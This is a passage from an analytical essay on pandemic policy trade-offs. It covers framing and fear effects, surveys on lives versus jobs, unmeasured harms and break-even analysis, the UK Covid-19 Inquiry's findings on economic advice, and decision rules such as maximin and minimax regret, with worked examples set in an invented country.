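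Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries between March and May 2020. The framing effect was 0.69 standard deviations, slightly larger than the 0.60 found before the pandemic. It was also larger among people who were more stressed or more worried about the virus.

This is only weak evidence that fear makes people more sensitive to wording. The links with stress and worry were very small, and the effect was larger than before the pandemic among women but not men. Rachev and colleagues recruited people through social media, so the two samples may have differed in other ways.

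Wording had much less effect on what people did about Covid-19. In Rachev and colleagues' survey, the size of the framing effect was unrelated to whether people said they were doing everything they could to limit the spread of the virus. *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* describes a more direct test, in which some people read that they had much to gain by following health advice and others read that they had much to lose by ignoring it. In 2022, Charles Dorison and colleagues reported the results from nearly 16,000 people in 84 countries. Warnings about losses made people more anxious but hardly changed their intentions, opinions of the policies or interest in learning more. *Persuasiveness of Public Health Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes the wider evidence on such messages as mixed.

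These results are compatible. In the disease problem, people have to choose between two unfamiliar programmes with no information except the wording. But people who read a message about hand-washing had already been hearing about the virus for weeks and had formed a view.

### When the harm comes from fighting the disease

Fear may also affect which harms people count. Philosophers and psychologists say that people "moralise" a practical question when they come to see it as one of right and wrong. *Moralization of Covid-19 health response* (Graso, Chen and Reynolds, 2020) tested whether people had moralised disease control and therefore accepted harms from it that they would have condemned elsewhere.

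The first study had 487 American participants and the second had 180 New Zealanders, according to AIER, a free-market institute that opposed lockdowns. The Americans read short stories and rated them on seven-point scales. In one story, a police officer abused his authority either to enforce Covid-19 restrictions or to catch speeding drivers. He detained the same number of people and prevented the same number of deaths in both versions, but participants were more willing to punish him when he was catching speeders. In another, people online ridiculed a public health expert. Participants found this more acceptable if he had argued against restrictions than if he had argued for them.

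The New Zealanders each read one of two research proposals that described the same methods. One was to study whether continuing the country's strategy of eliminating the virus might cause more suffering than abandoning it, and the other was to study the reverse. Medical Xpress' *Study highlights 'moralisation' of COVID response and restrictions* (2020) reports that participants who read the first proposal rated the methods as less rigorous, and the researchers as less trustworthy, than those who read the second did.

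The police story is the best evidence of a double standard because it holds both the harm and the benefit fixed. The other two results have a more innocent explanation. Someone who believes that opposing restrictions will get people killed has a reason to judge the expert more harshly. New Zealanders had seen elimination succeed with very few deaths, which gave them some reason to doubt a claim that it did more harm than good but would not justify rating identical methods as less rigorous.

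Liberals and very conservative Americans were each readier than the other group to condemn a scientist who challenged their own side. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Efforts to combat COVID-19 perceived as morally right*, very conservative Americans felt less outrage than liberals when a scientist argued against restrictions, but more when a scientist challenged a state's decision to keep businesses open.

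Participants who were more concerned about catching Covid-19 were also more willing to shame or punish a scientist who opposed restrictions. Chen suggested that people who feel most vulnerable may be especially likely to overlook the harm caused by fighting the disease. Or worried people may simply be harsher judges. In a survey of more than 900 Americans between March and May 2020, reported by Cambridge Network, people who were more afraid of the virus also judged wrongdoing unrelated to it more harshly.

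Moralising infection can be justified, since someone who goes to a party while infectious endangers others. For seven of the eight health issues tested in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, people moralised a behaviour more if they thought it harmed others, whereas harm to the person doing it made no detectable difference. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik (2022), in *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health*, accept that moralisation sometimes leads to good results, but argue that it can also be unjustified and that telling which requires a close look at the facts. Closing a clinic or a shop also harms people other than the person who decides to close it. An analyst comparing policies therefore has to count a death from a missed cancer diagnosis as fully as a death from infection.

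### Lives against jobs

Several researchers have asked people how many jobs they would give up to save lives. For *Health versus Wealth during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Lesschaeve, Glaurdić and Mochtak (2021) surveyed 7,049 people in Bosnia-Herzegovina, Croatia and Serbia in April and May 2020. Each person chose one of ten scenarios for ending restrictions. In the Bosnian version, the strictest scenario led to 200 deaths and a 30-percentage-point rise in unemployment, while the loosest led to 82,000 deaths and a 3-point rise.

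The strictest scenario was by far the most popular, chosen by more than 40 percent of people. Each step towards stricter rules raised unemployment by about 3 points, or roughly 39,000 jobs if Bosnia's labour force was about 1.3 million, but the steps saved very different numbers of lives. The first step from the loosest scenario saved 40,000 lives, with about one job lost for each. The last step saved only 200, with nearly 200 jobs lost for each. People saw only the totals, so many may not have realised how many jobs they had accepted losing for each extra life saved.

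Half the participants also read that most of the deaths would be among the old and most of the job losses among the young. This made them 4 percentage points more likely to accept some extra deaths in return for lower unemployment, and 56 percent were willing to do so. People who suspected that their government would keep some of its emergency powers were 9 points more likely to accept extra deaths than those who trusted it to give them up. They may have worried more about a permanent loss of freedom than about the virus or unemployment, and compared a long lockdown with that.

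The scenarios reflected the fears of the time, because the researchers had based them on views common in the media. In the loosest scenario, the virus killed 2 to 2.5 percent of the population, about three times the share in the Imperial team's unmitigated scenario for Great Britain. Yet unemployment rose by only 3 percentage points, which implies that people would have kept going to restaurants while one in every 40 or 50 of their neighbours died. The survey shows how people chose between those imagined futures, but a government that used it to set policy would have been relying on preferences between options it didn't have.

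Filippin and Mantovani (2025), in *Moral preferences over health-wealth trade-offs*, varied the number of jobs lost per life saved more systematically. In December 2021 they asked 2,490 people in Italy, Britain and the United States to make 25 choices each between a scenario with fewer deaths and one with fewer lost jobs. Overall, people chose fewer deaths 67 percent of the time. They did so 92 percent of the time when each life saved meant losing a quarter of a job, but only 40 percent of the time when it meant losing 100 jobs.

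If each lost job meant £30,000 less output, 100 jobs would be worth £3m. Most choices at that price favoured the jobs, so the typical value this survey's respondents put on a life was well below the £24m that Hargreaves Heap and colleagues found in the spring of 2020. Less fear may be part of the reason, because vaccines had arrived by the end of 2021, but the two surveys also used different questions and samples.

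Thirty-four percent of the British participants, 31 percent of the Americans and 15 percent of the Italians chose fewer deaths in all 25 of their choices. Filippin and Mantovani warn that people may give more weight to deaths in a hypothetical question than in a real decision, and their samples did not represent the three populations.

In Filippin and Mantovani's survey, older, more left-wing and more risk-averse people were more likely to choose fewer deaths. Having caught the virus, or lost a loved one to it, made no clear difference to people's choices overall. Bordalo and colleagues did find that experience shapes beliefs about Covid-19, but they asked people to estimate a danger, so memories could affect the answer, whereas Filippin and Mantovani told people how many would die. Fear may therefore distort people's predictions more than their judgement of what matters.

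### Sunstein changes his mind

In a February 2020 Bloomberg Opinion column, Sunstein applied probability neglect to the new virus. He wrote that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be" and recommended telling them how small their risk was. The Anchorage Daily News (2020) had carried a similar article on 1 February, which used earlier scares over Ebola and Zika to explain why people worried too much about the coronavirus. A New York Times article had also contrasted "rampant" fear with the 12 confirmed American cases.

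The availability heuristic can explain this reassurance as well as it explains panic. Ebola and Zika had done little harm in the United States, so Americans who remembered them could easily imagine another false alarm.

Sunstein was right that the average American had little chance of catching the virus that week, but the decision to prepare should have depended on the risk in the weeks ahead. If infections double every four days, as they did in Britain in mid-March, they increase 128-fold in four weeks, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 becomes about 1 in 800.

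UnHerd published an objection that required no hindsight: Sunstein could not know that people were exaggerating the threat, because he had begun his column by saying that nobody could specify its size. He had allowed for such uncertainty in a footnote to his 2002 essay, writing that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020) also rejects his application of probability neglect to Covid-19, and suggests that it may be the people who played down the threat whose behaviour needs explaining.

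By 26 March Sunstein had changed his mind. In *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, Sunstein (2020) said he had long criticized the precautionary principle, which calls for potentially expensive precautions when the science is uncertain. But he now thought the United States should continue such precautions even at a heavy economic cost. National Review quotes him as adding that Trump and others had been right to insist on balancing several considerations.

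Sunstein relied on an estimate by Michael Greenstone and Vishan Nigam of the University of Chicago that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths over seven months. Bloomberg valued preventing those deaths at $17 trillion, or $10m per death. Greenstone and Nigam used values that fell with age and put the total at about $8 trillion.

Sunstein had good reason to change his mind, since the evidence of danger was much stronger by late March. But Greenstone and Nigam took their baseline from the Imperial team's unmitigated scenario, so the 1.7 million included deaths that frightened Americans would have prevented on their own. The measures they studied were also milder than a stay-at-home order: isolating people with symptoms, asking their households to quarantine, and greatly reducing social contact for people over 70. The estimate was a strong argument for doing something,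 but it did not show that a general lockdown was worth its additional cost.

### In defence of fear

Fear can be useful before anyone has good numbers. A person who stays at home for two weeks because of a false alarm loses two weeks of ordinary life, but a country that waits two weeks during a real epidemic may face ten times as many infections. Fear can also do harm, since frightened people may avoid hospitals when they need treatment. The demographer Lyman Stone, quoted in UnHerd's reply to Sunstein, therefore went too far in thinking that people should cultivate the feeling that they were about to die so that they would follow advice. But much of the voluntary response of March 2020 came from fear, and it slowed the virus before many governments acted, though shops and restaurants lost a great deal of trade.

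The other defence is that an averted disaster leaves no evidence that it was coming. By mid-April 2020, some American economists and business leaders thought the country had overreacted. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Are We Overreacting to the Coronavirus?* (2020) reports that they compared the economic damage with a death toll that might reach only 55,000, about the same as a bad flu season. They used a forecast of deaths with precautions in place to judge whether precautions were necessary. The forecast was also much too low, as about 375,000 Americans died of Covid-19 that year.

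When a country takes precautions against a virus and avoids disaster, people learn little about how dangerous the virus was. Suppose someone thinks a new virus is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous, it will cause a disaster nine times in ten without precautions but only one time in ten with them. The country takes precautions and no disaster follows. The probability that the virus was dangerous falls only from 50 percent to 47 percent. If the country had taken no precautions and still escaped disaster, the probability would have fallen to 9 percent.

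This argument could excuse any precaution against any threat, so anyone who uses it needs evidence from elsewhere. For Covid-19, some came from the Italian province of Bergamo, where the virus had spread before people knew they needed to protect themselves. According to Istat, Italy's statistics office, deaths there from all causes in March 2020 were almost seven times their usual level. Those deaths showed that the danger was real, but not how many deaths a stay-at-home order would prevent in a country where people had already seen the news from Italy.

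### Testing a worst case

The USC Schaeffer Center article argues that when a risk is extreme, policy should rest on "credible worst-case scenarios". The difficulty is deciding which ones are credible. A worst case is informative if it could really happen and the policy would make it less likely. Someone who proposes one should be able to answer five questions:

1. What would have to happen, including how people would have to behave?
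2. How likely is that, and what evidence from a real place supports the estimate?
3. How much would the policy change the likelihood?
4. What is the worst case under the policy itself, and how likely is that?
5. What would people see, and by when, if the worst case were not going to happen?

The Imperial team's unmitigated scenario fails on the second question, because the public was very unlikely to carry on as normal. A shortage of critical-care beds does much better on these questions. On the team's assumptions, only about 700 deaths a day would have been enough to bring one about, and hospitals in northern Italy had already come close to a shortage or worse. An order that pushed R below 1 would have made a shortage less likely, and hospital figures would have shown within two or three weeks whether one was still on the way.

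Thirty percent unemployment was a credible worry in March 2020, but it was a poor argument for lifting stay-at-home orders. Most of the customers who had stopped going to American shops would have stayed away even without the orders, so lifting the orders would have done little to prevent mass unemployment among shop workers. Paying people's wages or replacing their lost income would have done more, and Bullard himself had called for the government to replace lost income during the shutdown. The worry was a stronger argument against closing factories, because fear of infection had not driven their customers away.

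The invented country shows roughly how likely a worst case has to be before it changes a decision. Targeted measures cost £30.8bn there, £3.2bn less than lockdown. But suppose they might fail completely and leave the country with the unmitigated epidemic, at £62bn, while lockdown would certainly prevent this. Lockdown is then better if the chance of failure is more than about 10 percent. A minister who thinks the chance is 1 percent should still choose targeted measures, even though failure would be terrible, and one who thinks it is 20 percent should choose lockdown.

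Evidence from places already facing a threat can change a decision quickly. In December 2021, when newspapers reported that Omicron might kill 6,000 people a day in Britain, doctors in South Africa were already treating large numbers of people with the variant. If it had been as deadly as that figure implied, South African hospitals would have filled with severely ill patients within weeks. Instead, the doctors reported milder illness, which gave British ministers a reason to doubt the worst case before they had to decide on another lockdown.

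## What can be done about harms nobody has measured?

An unquantified harm is one that analysts believe is real but have no usable number for. British ministers could test their fears about Omicron against what South African doctors were already seeing, but in the spring of 2020 no country had reliable figures for many of the harms that people feared from the disease and from lockdown.

On the disease's side, nobody knew how many survivors would stay ill for months or years, or how many more people would die if hospitals ran out of beds. Ferguson and colleagues left the extra deaths from a bed shortage out of their estimate of 510,000 deaths. Nobody had a figure for grief either, or for how losing a parent affects a child.

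The harms of restrictions included lost schooling, delayed medical treatment, isolation and lost liberty. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry notes that the "Stay At Home" slogan risked discouraging people who needed treatment from leaving the house. The political scientist Stephen Macedo argues in Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025) that, for many people, a ban on religious services was a severe harm in itself.

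Several of these harms belong on both sides of the comparison, because either the restrictions or the epidemic can cause them. Treatment can come late because of a lockdown or because Covid-19 patients have filled the hospital. Parmet (2026) points out in *Reflections and Revisionism* that care-home residents suffered when the homes banned visitors and also when their friends and neighbours died.

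### Lost learning and lasting illness

Researchers have since estimated some of these harms. Much of the evidence on schooling comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. In *COVID-19, School Closures, and Student Learning Outcomes*, Jakubowski, Gajderowicz and Patrinos (2025) compared the 2022 results with the trend in earlier rounds. Mathematics scores were about 14 percent of a standard deviation below that trend, or roughly seven months of learning, and the losses were greater where schools had closed for longer.

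That figure measures the loss against a world without the pandemic, so it includes lessons that pupils would have missed even with schools open, through illness, absent teachers and worry. Swedish mathematics scores fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation between 2018 and 2022, although Sweden kept most schools for under-16s open. Closures clearly did damage, but an analyst should not attribute all seven months to them.

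Estimates of lasting illness, or long Covid, have a similar problem. *Global Prevalence of Long COVID, Its Subtypes, and Risk Factors* (Hou and colleagues, 2025) pooled 144 studies and estimated that 36 percent of infected people had lasting symptoms. But tiredness and breathlessness are also common in people who have never had the virus. An earlier Dutch study by Ballering and colleagues found symptoms in about 21 percent of people some months after they caught Covid-19, compared with 9 percent of similar people who had not caught it. The virus therefore probably caused the symptoms in about one infected person in eight.

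One in eight is still a very large number of people, and in March 2020 the figure in almost every analysis was none.

### Why a blank counts as zero

A cost-benefit total is a sum, so leaving out an item has the same effect as entering it as zero. Even if an analyst writes "not estimated" beside lost schooling, the total is the same as it would be if no child had lost anything.

Leaving unmeasured harms out of a comparison favours the policy whose harms are harder to count. In March 2020 epidemiologists could estimate deaths under each policy, but nobody could estimate lost learning, so comparing the available numbers made restrictions look better than they were. By the summer, economists had monthly figures for output but still no good figures for lasting illness. Comparing lost output with deaths alone then made restrictions look worse than they were.

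People sometimes give weight to unknown harms when they decide for themselves. The philosophers O'Connor and Weatherall argue that in 2020 most Americans found the known economic costs easier to accept than the uncertain health risks. In a poll they cite from late April, 80 percent approved of stay-at-home orders. That preference may have been reasonable, but people can't question the weight it gives the unknown harm, because nobody has stated it.

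### A worked example

In the invented country, lockdown averts 15,000 more deaths than voluntary response does and costs a further £9bn. Suppose that the government values each death averted at £900,000, a little more than the £700,000 in the earlier calculations:

15,000 × £900,000 − £9bn = £4.5bn

In a break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how large an unmeasured effect would have to be to reverse the decision. On measured effects alone, lockdown has a net benefit of £4.5bn, so the decision would reverse only if the unmeasured harm it causes exceeded the unmeasured harm it prevents by more than £4.5bn.

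It is hard to judge whether loneliness could amount to a £4.5bn loss, so a figure per person is more useful. On the Imperial team's assumptions, a country where an unmitigated epidemic kills 80,000 has about 11 million people. The threshold is then about £410 each or, at £70,000 per QALY, a little over two days of healthy life. Allen's figure of two months of life lost per year of lockdown implies a loss of about 12 days over ten weeks, which is several times the threshold and would reverse the verdict. If the lockdown order caused only a tenth of that loss, the figure would be just over one day and the verdict would stand.

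The analyst can do the same for a single harm. If the lockdown also closes schools to 1.5 million pupils, £4.5bn is £3,000 per pupil, or half a percent of lifetime earnings of £600,000. A year of school typically raises earnings by about 9 percent, so permanently losing three weeks of learning would be enough to reverse the verdict on the lockdown. Given what the PISA results later showed, this is a strong reason to consider a lockdown that leaves schools open. Irons and Raftery's conclusion about American school closures also supports considering one.

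Counting lasting illness adds to the benefits of lockdown. If 0.9 percent of infected people die, averting 15,000 deaths means preventing about 1.7 million infections. One in eight of those, or about 210,000, would have led to lasting symptoms. If each person affected would have lost a fifth of their quality of life for six months, lockdown prevents a further £1.5bn of harm. If the symptoms would have lasted two and a half years, it prevents more than £7bn. Lockdown brings these benefits only if people avoid infection altogether, or are infected later, when a vaccine makes lasting illness less likely.

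When the evidence supports a range but no single figure, an analyst can use bounds, the lowest and highest plausible values of an effect. Suppose that lockdown's unmeasured harms lie between £2bn and £8bn, and the unmeasured harms it prevents lie between £1bn and £5bn. The net harm is then between −£3bn and £7bn. The threshold of £4.5bn falls inside that range, so the analyst can't tell whether lockdown is better. Now suppose that keeping schools open lowers the first range to between £1bn and £4bn and hardly changes the death toll. The net harm can no longer exceed £3bn, so lockdown is better for every value within the bounds. This conclusion is only as reliable as the bounds, and experts often draw them too narrowly, as the WHO's statisticians did for Germany's excess deaths.

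Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions and recording what happens to the result. The table shows how much net unmeasured harm it would take to cancel lockdown's lead under different assumptions:

| Deaths averted | At £700,000 per death | At £900,000 per death | At £1.2m per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −£2bn | £0 | £3bn |
| 15,000 | £1.5bn | £4.5bn | £9bn |
| 20,000 | £5bn | £9bn | £15bn |

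Where the figure is negative, lockdown can be justified only if its unmeasured benefits exceed the shortfall. A lockdown that averts only 10,000 deaths also prevents fewer cases of lasting illness, so anyone who lowers the estimate of deaths averted should also lower the estimate of illness prevented.

Some effects can't be estimated even as a range. Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulation, tells federal agencies to describe important effects that they can't quantify and to work out how large those effects would have to be to change the result. Liberty is the obvious example. An analyst who can't put a price on it can still tell the minister that, if nothing else is missing from the calculation, a ten-week lockdown is worthwhile unless the average person values the lost freedom at more than about £41 a week. The minister may think that figure far too low for a widow living alone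 and too high for a family with a garden. The analyst can't settle that question, but the minister at least knows that the decision depends on it.

A bare list of unmeasured harms is much weaker. If a paper reports the number of deaths to the nearest thousand and then mentions "impacts on wellbeing", a busy reader will remember the deaths.

### What British ministers had to work with

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), found little evidence that decision-makers in any of the four nations received substantive economic modelling and analysis. Hallett concluded that this lack "inevitably hampered" their ability to weigh one harm against another.

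SAGE, the government's scientific advisory committee, did not consider economic consequences, and there was no equivalent committee for economics. The government relied on the Treasury, which had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that the Treasury modelled the effects of some individual decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work. It did not estimate the economic damage from a lockdown, in jobs or activity, or the damage from not locking down. One reason was that officials did not think they could identify a suitable counterfactual.

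Human behaviour did make the analysis difficult. Lombardelli called it a "key driver" of the outcome, and Jonathan Price, the Welsh government's chief economist, said a full cost-benefit analysis was hard because people changed their behaviour even without restrictions. But Hallett notes that the Treasury never used SPI-B, the group of behavioural scientists advising SAGE. Outside economists, including Miles, Stedman and Heald, also published rough estimates within months. Those estimates were poor in several ways, but other people could see the assumptions and correct them. A break-even analysis does not need a forecast of every harm. With just a range for lost output and a range for deaths, officials could have told the prime minister how bad the other harms had to be for the costs and benefits to balance.

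A missing estimate can favour the side that is easier to describe, as the Treasury's advice in September 2020 shows. Scientists were recommending a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to slow the second wave. A Treasury briefing for the chancellor called its economic effects "catastrophic" and "severe" and advised him to "push back strongly". The briefing did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker, as infections kept rising. The Imperial report had the opposite gap, because it estimated the deaths and left out the social costs.

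In October 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, was still writing, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis". Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had the expertise. Hallett judged that their confidence in the Treasury was misplaced.

Scotland and Wales did somewhat better at setting up structures. In April 2020 Scotland adopted a "four harms" framework, which covered the pandemic's economic and wider social effects as well as its effects on health, but it did not set up a group to apply the framework until October. Wales set up a socio-economic group in July, but it concentrated on the medium and long term. Northern Ireland had no formal structure for economic advice. The advice that reached London covered social harms no better than economic ones. The BBC reports that there was no formal way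 to assess effects on mental health, education or deprivation.

Hallett wants the Treasury to be ready to model counterfactuals from the start of the next pandemic. This is not one of her 19 formal recommendations, and the Cabinet Office organised its *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) around those recommendations.

UnHerd (2025) made a similar complaint about her own report, objecting that she concedes that lockdowns did immense harm but never weighs it against their benefits. The objection is fair. The Inquiry defends the governments' decision to lock down on 23 March 2020 on the ground that deaths would otherwise have been unacceptable. That may be right, but it doesn't take into account the harm lockdown did.

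### Were the costs left out on purpose?

Macedo and his Princeton colleague Frances Lee make a broader accusation about the United States in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue that pandemic plans written before 2020 rated the evidence for most restrictions as weak and warned of high costs. Macedo told Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that the plans urged officials to be frank about both points. He and Lee argue that governments set the plans aside when the virus came, and that universities, journalists and scientists failed to press them on the costs. Lee says in Princeton SPIA's *Five Years Later, Princeton Researchers Assess the Political Failures* (2025) that the lack of any risk-benefit analysis "completely short-circuited the whole process".

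The book does not allege a conspiracy, although Parmet, a professor of public health law, thinks much of it hints at one. In interviews, Lee mostly blames failures of attention. She mentions panic and wishful thinking, and she told Undark that epidemiologists had "tunnel vision" about infection and belonged to a class that could stay at home fairly comfortably. The book comes closest to alleging a deliberate choice when it claims that academics saw questions about trade-offs as not worth asking or too uncomfortable to ask.

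The first of Parmet's two replies is that epidemiologists who modelled deaths and ignored "collateral costs" may have been keeping to their own subject, as Macedo and Lee themselves tell experts to do at the end of their book. This is a good defence of the modellers but not of the governments, which needed someone else to estimate those costs and, in Britain at least, mostly acted without such estimates.

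Her second reply is that experts discussed the harms of restrictions all along. In March 2020 she helped write an open letter in which hundreds of scholars insisted that any compulsory measures come with protection from job loss and hardship. She also took part in many online symposia about trade-offs and co-edited two volumes of recommendations on how to help low-paid workers and minorities. These examples show that experts did raise the subject, but most of them concern how to reduce the harms of restrictions, which a person can do without asking whether a particular restriction was worth imposing.

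Parmet also accuses Macedo and Lee of omissions of their own. She says they ignore the harm of losing a parent and the fear that older people felt, and dismiss long Covid too casually, relying partly on a magazine article. A critical care doctor near Boston argues in Boston Review that the virus itself did the truly disproportionate harm to working-class people. He writes that the intensive care units where he works filled so fast that staff had to send critically ill patients elsewhere.

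In their contribution to that debate, Macedo and Lee deny claiming that restrictions achieved nothing. They say the benefits "remain unproven", because American states and European countries with stricter rules did not have clearly lower mortality before vaccines arrived. They also cite a study of 181 countries by Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel, who ran nearly 100,000 versions of their statistical model and found no definitive pattern. Other researchers disagree. A critic writing in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy, and Public Health* calls their review of the science seriously flawed and says 300,000 American deaths could have been averted before vaccines were widely available.

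Even if Macedo and Lee are right about the evidence, an unproven benefit is not necessarily zero, though they sometimes treat it as if it were. They criticise experts for treating unmeasured costs as if they did not exist, but they do the same with unmeasured benefits when they ask what would be the point of enduring the toll of lockdown if mortality "was not measurably reduced". In the worked example, lockdown is worth its lost output once it averts 10,000 deaths. A study too imprecise to distinguish 15,000 averted deaths from none would find no significant effect, and the government still wouldn't know whether the lockdown was worth it.

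There is therefore strong evidence that governments neglected the harms, but little evidence that experts hid them. O'Connor and Weatherall add that the full harm from lost learning may not be measurable for decades, so even honest advisers could not have given any government the figure in time.

### Who has to prove the case?

Macedo and Lee's question makes more sense as a claim about the burden of proof. If whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to show that the benefits are real, an unproven benefit counts for nothing, and rightly so. The philosophers Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, gave this argument its best-known form in May 2020. It has two premises:

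1. A state may restrict basic liberties only if it has strong evidence that it needs to, just as it may not imprison someone without good evidence of guilt.
2. Governments that imposed lockdowns relied on data and models that were not good enough.

They conclude that leaders failed in their duty, whether or not lockdown was the best policy. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a drug on a guess does wrong even if the patient recovers.

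The main reply, van Basshuysen and White's *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (2021), disputes the second premise. Brennan and colleagues had pointed to an early World Health Organization figure of 3.4 percent for the death rate, which was far too high because it counted only reported cases. But the Imperial team had used 0.9 percent of all infections, which later research supported. Brennan and colleagues had also called the team's forecasts of intensive care demand too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and White found that the scenario closest to what Britain actually did had a predicted peak of 4,000 beds. At the real peak, Covid-19 patients filled about 3,900 in England alone.

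This answers the charge that the model exaggerated. It is weaker support for the claim that the evidence justified a lockdown, because a model of deaths and hospital beds can be accurate without covering the harms a lockdown causes. Van Basshuysen and White accept that the evidence in March 2020 was hurried and unusually uncertain, and they leave open whether lockdowns were justified.

They question the first premise only in passing, but that objection may matter more. Following the philosopher Tom Sorell, they define an emergency as a situation that risks great harm and requires quick action to prevent it. Demanding the usual standard of evidence in an emergency in effect rules out acting at all. A court can adjourn a trial to wait for better evidence while little changes outside, but in mid-March 2020 infections in Britain were more than tripling each week.

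Another weakness of the comparison with prison is that people disagree about which mistake is worse in an epidemic, whereas most agree that a court should free a defendant for lack of proof, even at some risk to the public. A rule that puts the whole burden of proof on one side treats every unmeasured harm that lockdown might cause as real but disregards those it might prevent. Someone else could put the burden on people who want to go out and may infect their neighbours. Favouring liberty can be defended, because a lockdown order coerces people who have done nothing wrong, but it is a moral judgement that an analyst should state openly.

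One way a government might allow for unmeasured harms is to require a lockdown's measured benefits to be at least twice its measured costs. In the worked example, the benefits are one and a half times the costs, so the lockdown fails this test, although it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. People can then argue about whether the margin should be two or one and a quarter, and whether it should shrink when delay is dangerous. Formal decision rules are another way to handle this uncertainty.

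In a later exchange, the philosophers disagreed about what they had been arguing over. According to van Basshuysen and White, their opponents insisted that saying leaders had not met their burden was different from saying whether lockdowns were justified. The distinction is sound, and it makes the original argument narrower than many readers thought.

The argument also becomes stronger with time, because Brennan and colleagues applied it to continuing a lockdown as well as to starting one. A government can defend a three-week order on weak evidence if it uses those weeks to collect better evidence, such as by testing random samples of the public or estimating the harm the order does. By October 2020 the British government had had seven months, and it still could not tell the prime minister how much harm another lockdown would do or how much harm would result without one.

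## How should one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

A minister who knew the chance of every outcome could compare policies by their average results. In the spring of 2020, nobody knew how many people had caught the virus, so nobody could be sure how deadly it was. The economist Charles Manski and his colleague Francesca Molinari calculated the ranges that the data allowed under weak assumptions, such as that untested people were less likely to be infected than tested people. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) reports their finding that by 24 April between 1.7 and 61.8 percent of New York's population had been infected, and that the virus had killed between 0.1 and 4.9 percent of those infected.

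Decision theorists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown or disputed. They have proposed several rules for choosing under ambiguity, and two governments that agree on the facts can reach different decisions by following different rules.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose a new virus will turn out to be either severe or mild, and a government must choose its policy before it finds out. The table gives the total loss from deaths and lost output, in billions of pounds.

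| Policy | Loss if severe | Loss if mild | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Moderate | 90 | 25 | 90 | 30 |
| Light | 150 | 10 | 150 | 90 |

The expected loss of a policy is its average loss, weighted by probability. If p is the chance that the virus is severe, then

expected loss = p × loss if severe + (1 − p) × loss if mild

Light measures have the lowest expected loss when p is below 20 percent, moderate measures when it is between 20 and about 45 percent, and strict measures when it is higher. A government that can't tell which range p falls in can't use expected loss to choose among them.

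Maximin needs no probabilities. The government chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad. Here it chooses strict measures, which never lose more than £60bn. It would still choose them if it learned that the chance of severity was one in a million, even though they would then almost certainly waste £40bn. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2024) prove that a policymaker who uses maximin similarly keeps the existing policy, whatever the data show, in a large class of problems where data only partly reveal whether a new policy is better.

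Regret is the gap between the result of the chosen policy and the best result any available policy would have achieved in the same circumstances. If the virus is severe, the best available result is a loss of £60bn, so a government that chose moderate measures has a regret of £30bn. If the virus is mild, the best result is a loss of £10bn, and the same government has a regret of £15bn. Under minimax regret, the government finds the largest regret for each policy and chooses the policy for which it is smallest, which here is moderate measures, at £30bn. Manski favours this rule because a policy with a small maximum regret is never far from the best one.

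### Adding an option

Now suppose the government could also seal the country off completely, which would lose £20bn if the virus is severe and £120bn if it is mild. Sealing has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of severity is above about 64 percent. A government using maximin would still choose strict measures, because sealing could lose £120bn. But the new option changes every regret in the severe case:

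| Policy | Regret if severe | Regret if mild | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Strict | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Moderate | 70 | 15 | 70 |
| Light | 130 | 0 | 130 |

Under minimax regret, the government now switches from moderate to strict measures, even though it has learned nothing new about the virus or either policy and does not intend to seal the country. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that minimax regret violates "menu independence", the principle that the choice between two options should not depend on which others are available.

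Regret has its own baseline, the best available result in each state, and sealing lowers that baseline in the severe case from £60bn to £20bn. An adviser who wants strict measures can therefore get them by adding a more extreme plan to the list. An island might be able to seal itself off, but if a country with long land borders could not, including the plan repeats the mistake that Demsetz called the nirvana approach, because the government would be measuring its regret against a result it could not achieve.

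If sealing really was possible, the switch has some justification, because moderate measures would then have led to a larger avoidable loss in a severe epidemic. An inquiry would probably say so, which may matter to a minister who fears blame, but strict measures would be no better for the public than they were before.

Maximin has the opposite weakness. Adding an option that the government would not choose does not affect the choice, but changing the baseline can. Suppose an analyst leaves out the total losses and reports only how each policy compares with light measures. Strict measures then save £90bn if the virus is severe and cost £40bn if it is mild, while moderate measures save £60bn or cost £15bn. The worst result is a cost of £40bn for strict measures, £15bn for moderate ones and nothing for light ones, so a government using maximin now chooses light measures.

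People on both sides in 2020 could argue from the worst case. *Epidemic responses under uncertainty* (Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis, 2023) quotes Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, who on 9 March was "very resistant" to measures that might not help but would take away people's livelihoods. His worst case was that people would lose their livelihoods for nothing, and he judged that loss against leaving the city open. Someone who feared overflowing hospitals was also thinking of a worst case, but was counting the whole loss from the epidemic.

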